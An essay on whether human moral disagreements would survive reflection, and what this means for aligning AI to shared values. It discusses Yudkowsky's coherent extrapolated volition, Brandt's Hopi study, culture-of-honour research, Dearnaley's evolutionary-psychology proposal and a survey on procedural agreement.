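Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) suggests how people who seem to disagree about morality might share underlying values. In its example, Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it is not. Yudkowsky compares a person's morality to a program whose full output the person has never seen, so Bob can be wrong about what his own morality implies. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, be confused about consciousness, or give weight to a Christian upbringing he no longer trusts. If he corrected these errors, he might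 agree with Sally.

These errors are all Bob's, but a Christian could draw up a similar list for Sally, who may have absorbed the assumptions of secular friends or never thought hard about when a person begins to exist. The possibility of error is therefore a reason to expect both of them to change their views, but not to expect them to agree.

Yudkowsky accepts that Bob and Sally might have different moralities, but he thinks it would be extreme to say so of a fellow human, and he recommends treating opponents as people who can be persuaded. This is good advice for arguing, but it gives little evidence about whether people would end up agreeing. In the comments, one reader refused to eat steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, and asked whether any discovery about cattle could resolve the disagreement with people who do eat it. Another replied that he accepted those facts and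 still thought eating steak was a good idea.

### How well-informed people could still disagree

Upbringing affects what people care about as well as what they believe. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes a framework for how culture shapes the values people acquire, a question it says earlier research neglected. Suppose a woman's parents taught her to value obedience. Learning where this value came from need not weaken it. She may think her parents taught her something true, while someone who prizes independence would say they biased her. An AI that tried to remove the effects of upbringing would have to decide which of them was right.

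Temperament could have a similar effect. Two people might agree on exactly how much risk a freer society involves, yet one might find the risk exciting and the other frightening without either being mistaken.

People may also reach different conclusions because they hear the same arguments in a different order. Imagine someone's support for a principle on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. One argument moves them halfway from wherever they are towards 1, and another moves them halfway towards 0:

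| Order | Start | After first argument | After second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The two orders leave the person on opposite sides of the midpoint. More time does not help in this example, because if the person keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, their support ends up alternating between one-third and two-thirds.

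A perfect reasoner would weigh two arguments together regardless of which it heard first, so an AI could treat the effect of order as an error and correct it. Correcting it is harder when an argument changes what a person cares about, because there may be no neutral starting point from which to weigh the next one. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of the same person would probably design different AIs. Under his proposal, such unpredictability is a reason for the AI to hold back, so it would do less the more that order matters.

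Selfish and tribal wishes raise a different problem, because people can have the same kind of wish and still conflict. If two people each want their own group to win, a psychologist could correctly record the same motive in both, but they want incompatible outcomes. Knowing every fact about the conflict would not change that. Reflection could help only by changing the wish, for example if both came to prefer a fair peace. Yudkowsky's conditions allow for this, since many people wish they were less selfish and living together may make people kinder. But someone who is proud of putting their own group first may wish to be even more loyal to it.

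### Disagreements that might survive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people disagree about what is good and bad. To test whether a disagreement is fundamental, modern philosophers ask whether it would survive if both sides agreed on all the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned well and set aside their own interests. If it would not, the disagreement has a "defusing" explanation, meaning that it comes from something other than a difference in basic values.

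The best-known candidate for a fundamental disagreement comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi of Arizona in the middle of the twentieth century. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One Hopi told him that nobody objected, though many other Americans would have. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain the difference, such as that animals feel no pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife, but the Hopi he spoke to held neither belief. They even seemed to consider animals closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude.

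Critics such as the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubt that Brandt could know this. He could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The Hopi might have understood the game differently, perhaps as part of how children learn about animals. Adults who did not object to the game may also not have approved of it.

In a 2008 essay, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for firmer evidence in psychology, drawing on research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into the culture of honour among white people in the American South. In one experiment, employers across the United States received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The victim had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, then challenged him to step outside. Southern employers responded more sympathetically than northern ones, but not when the applicant admitted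 to stealing a car instead.

Doris and Plakias could not find a plausible factual dispute or error of reasoning behind this contrast, and tentatively concluded that some moral disagreement is fundamental. But southerners may believe that a man who ignores an insult invites further attacks, which is a factual belief and may even be true where they live. The philosopher C. D. Meyers also disputed their conclusion, arguing in 2013 that people on the two sides of such disputes agree about moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, rejects Meyers's argument. Even if Meyers is right, northerners and southerners may weigh life and honour differently, and so still disagree about the killing.

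These cases are hard to settle because nobody has observed people who know all the facts and reason without error. Those who expect convergence can attribute any remaining disagreement to an undiscovered mistake, and those who doubt it can reply that no mistake has been found. In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) says that philosophers exaggerate the problem because there is little moral disagreement. Whether that is true depends on what counts as disagreement, since people in different societies agree much more about which considerations matter than about how much each one matters.

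Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition corrects people's mistakes, as the philosophers' test does, but it also lets people become who they wish to be. This could end some fundamental disagreements. For example, it would end the one between Brandt's Hopi and his other Americans if both wished they were kinder to animals. It could also create new disagreements between people who agree today but have different ideals.

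### Keeping only what most people share

If some disagreements would survive reflection, a developer could define human values in a way that excludes them. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Roger Dearnaley, December 2025) proposes that AI systems should learn the preferences humans evolved to have, from a liking for flowers and mild weather to a sense of fairness. Dearnaley thinks this is a clearer target than coherent extrapolated volition because scientists can study evolved preferences, while nobody can yet say whether extrapolation would converge.

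Dearnaley argues that these preferences rank some outcomes but not all, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. For example, evolved intuitions clearly rank human extinction below both a society that favours individual freedom and one that favours social cohesion, but they do not rank the two societies against each other. An AI could adopt a complete ranking with either society first without violating human values as Dearnaley defines them. In the comments on his post, he says the definition covers what the great majority of people agree on and is "silent" on the rest.

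He still thinks some reflection is necessary, because evolved preferences can be harmful in modern conditions. For example, people like sugar but do not want diabetes. In such cases, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, though perhaps without fully extrapolating their preferences.

One reader objected that the evidence for conflict within human values is stronger than the evidence for almost anything else, and that evolution favours loyalty to one's own tribe over concern for everyone. Dearnaley replied that in a world with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. The reader answered that technologically advanced tribes were destroying each other at that moment. Dearnaley's reply is a good argument for caring about everyone, but it relies on reflection about modern dangers, because evolved intuitions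 alone would not lead to that conclusion.

The same reader suspected that people share few values on the questions that matter. Dearnaley had considered the possibility that 2–4% of people carry genes for different values, and said he had not specified what to do about them. The reader thought politics looked more like an even split over values that people cannot satisfy individually, the way they can choose their own flowers. Abortion is an example, because a country has to have one law or another.

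Another reader saw the proposal as more a continuation of coherent extrapolated volition than a replacement for it. Dearnaley largely agreed, and said that calling it an "alternative" was an oversimplification. He also admits that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. His definition would give an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone. But it leaves out most of what people disagree about, so it would help little with the disputes that make them look for shared values.

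### Agreeing on a procedure instead

People who cannot agree on an answer may still agree on how to find one. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with the average of the two, but both could agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about morality could agree to an AI that extrapolates everyone's wishes, especially before anyone knows the result.

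The comparison is weakest in assuming that there is a fact to converge on. An electron has a mass whatever scientists think, so a better method should bring their estimates together. There may be no such fact about how much freedom is worth, and Arbital itself calls it unlikely that every human is asking the same moral question.

In 2022 a research team surveyed about 1,000 Americans to test whether people would accept a procedure that went against them. The participants were recruited online and were not representative of the country. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think it immoral said that strong evidence of consciousness in the fetus would not change their minds. Over 80% thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years. These answers suggest that facts alone would not end the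 dispute, although people may be bad at predicting their own reactions.

Participants then rated seven descriptions of a good social policy:

- an elected or otherwise representative body creates it
- a team of world-class experts creates it
- it maximises happiness
- most people consent to it
- the participant's friends and family agree with it
- it comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
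- it results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

Participants first rated these without any scenario. They then imagined a future society of well-meaning, highly educated people who were much cleverer than anyone today. Finally, they imagined that this society had come to hold the opposite of their own moral view, either in general or on abortion.

Average support was highest for the future society. Support fell when the conclusions went against the participant's views, most of all on abortion, but stayed positive for every option except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular choice overall. The researchers took this as mild evidence that an AI aligned to a procedure would have wider public support than one aligned to particular moral beliefs.

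The evidence is mild because the questions never mentioned AI and people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers. At least two of the options, maximising happiness and winning most people's consent, describe what a policy should achieve rather than how to choose one. A positive average can also hide a large minority that would refuse.

Most participants also expected each procedure to produce results closer to their own views. The more strongly people expected this, the more they tended to support the procedure, although the correlations were all below 0.5. Opponents on abortion cannot both be right about this, so some of the agreement might disappear once one side had lost. Losers often accept elections because they can try again in a few years and because the law protects some of their rights until then. A powerful AI that acted on one prediction of what humanity would want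 after reflection might not give the losers a second chance. Yudkowsky does want people to take over by voting directly once they know enough, but he would not write a list of rights into the initial design because he expects he would get some of them wrong.

Choosing the procedure also requires moral judgments, and details that look technical, such as what happens if people fail to agree, can decide the outcome. Yudkowsky added a warning about this to Arbital's account in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them is made dictator at random, with everyone equally likely to be chosen. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If, for the other 99%, the future they want is worth 1, an empty future 0 and the hell −100, then the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. The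 majority would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell, because that would leave the majority with 0.

The procedure must also specify whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and use their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Sally could accept that starting point, but Bob might object that it leaves out fetuses, and he and Sally were arguing about whether fetuses should count.
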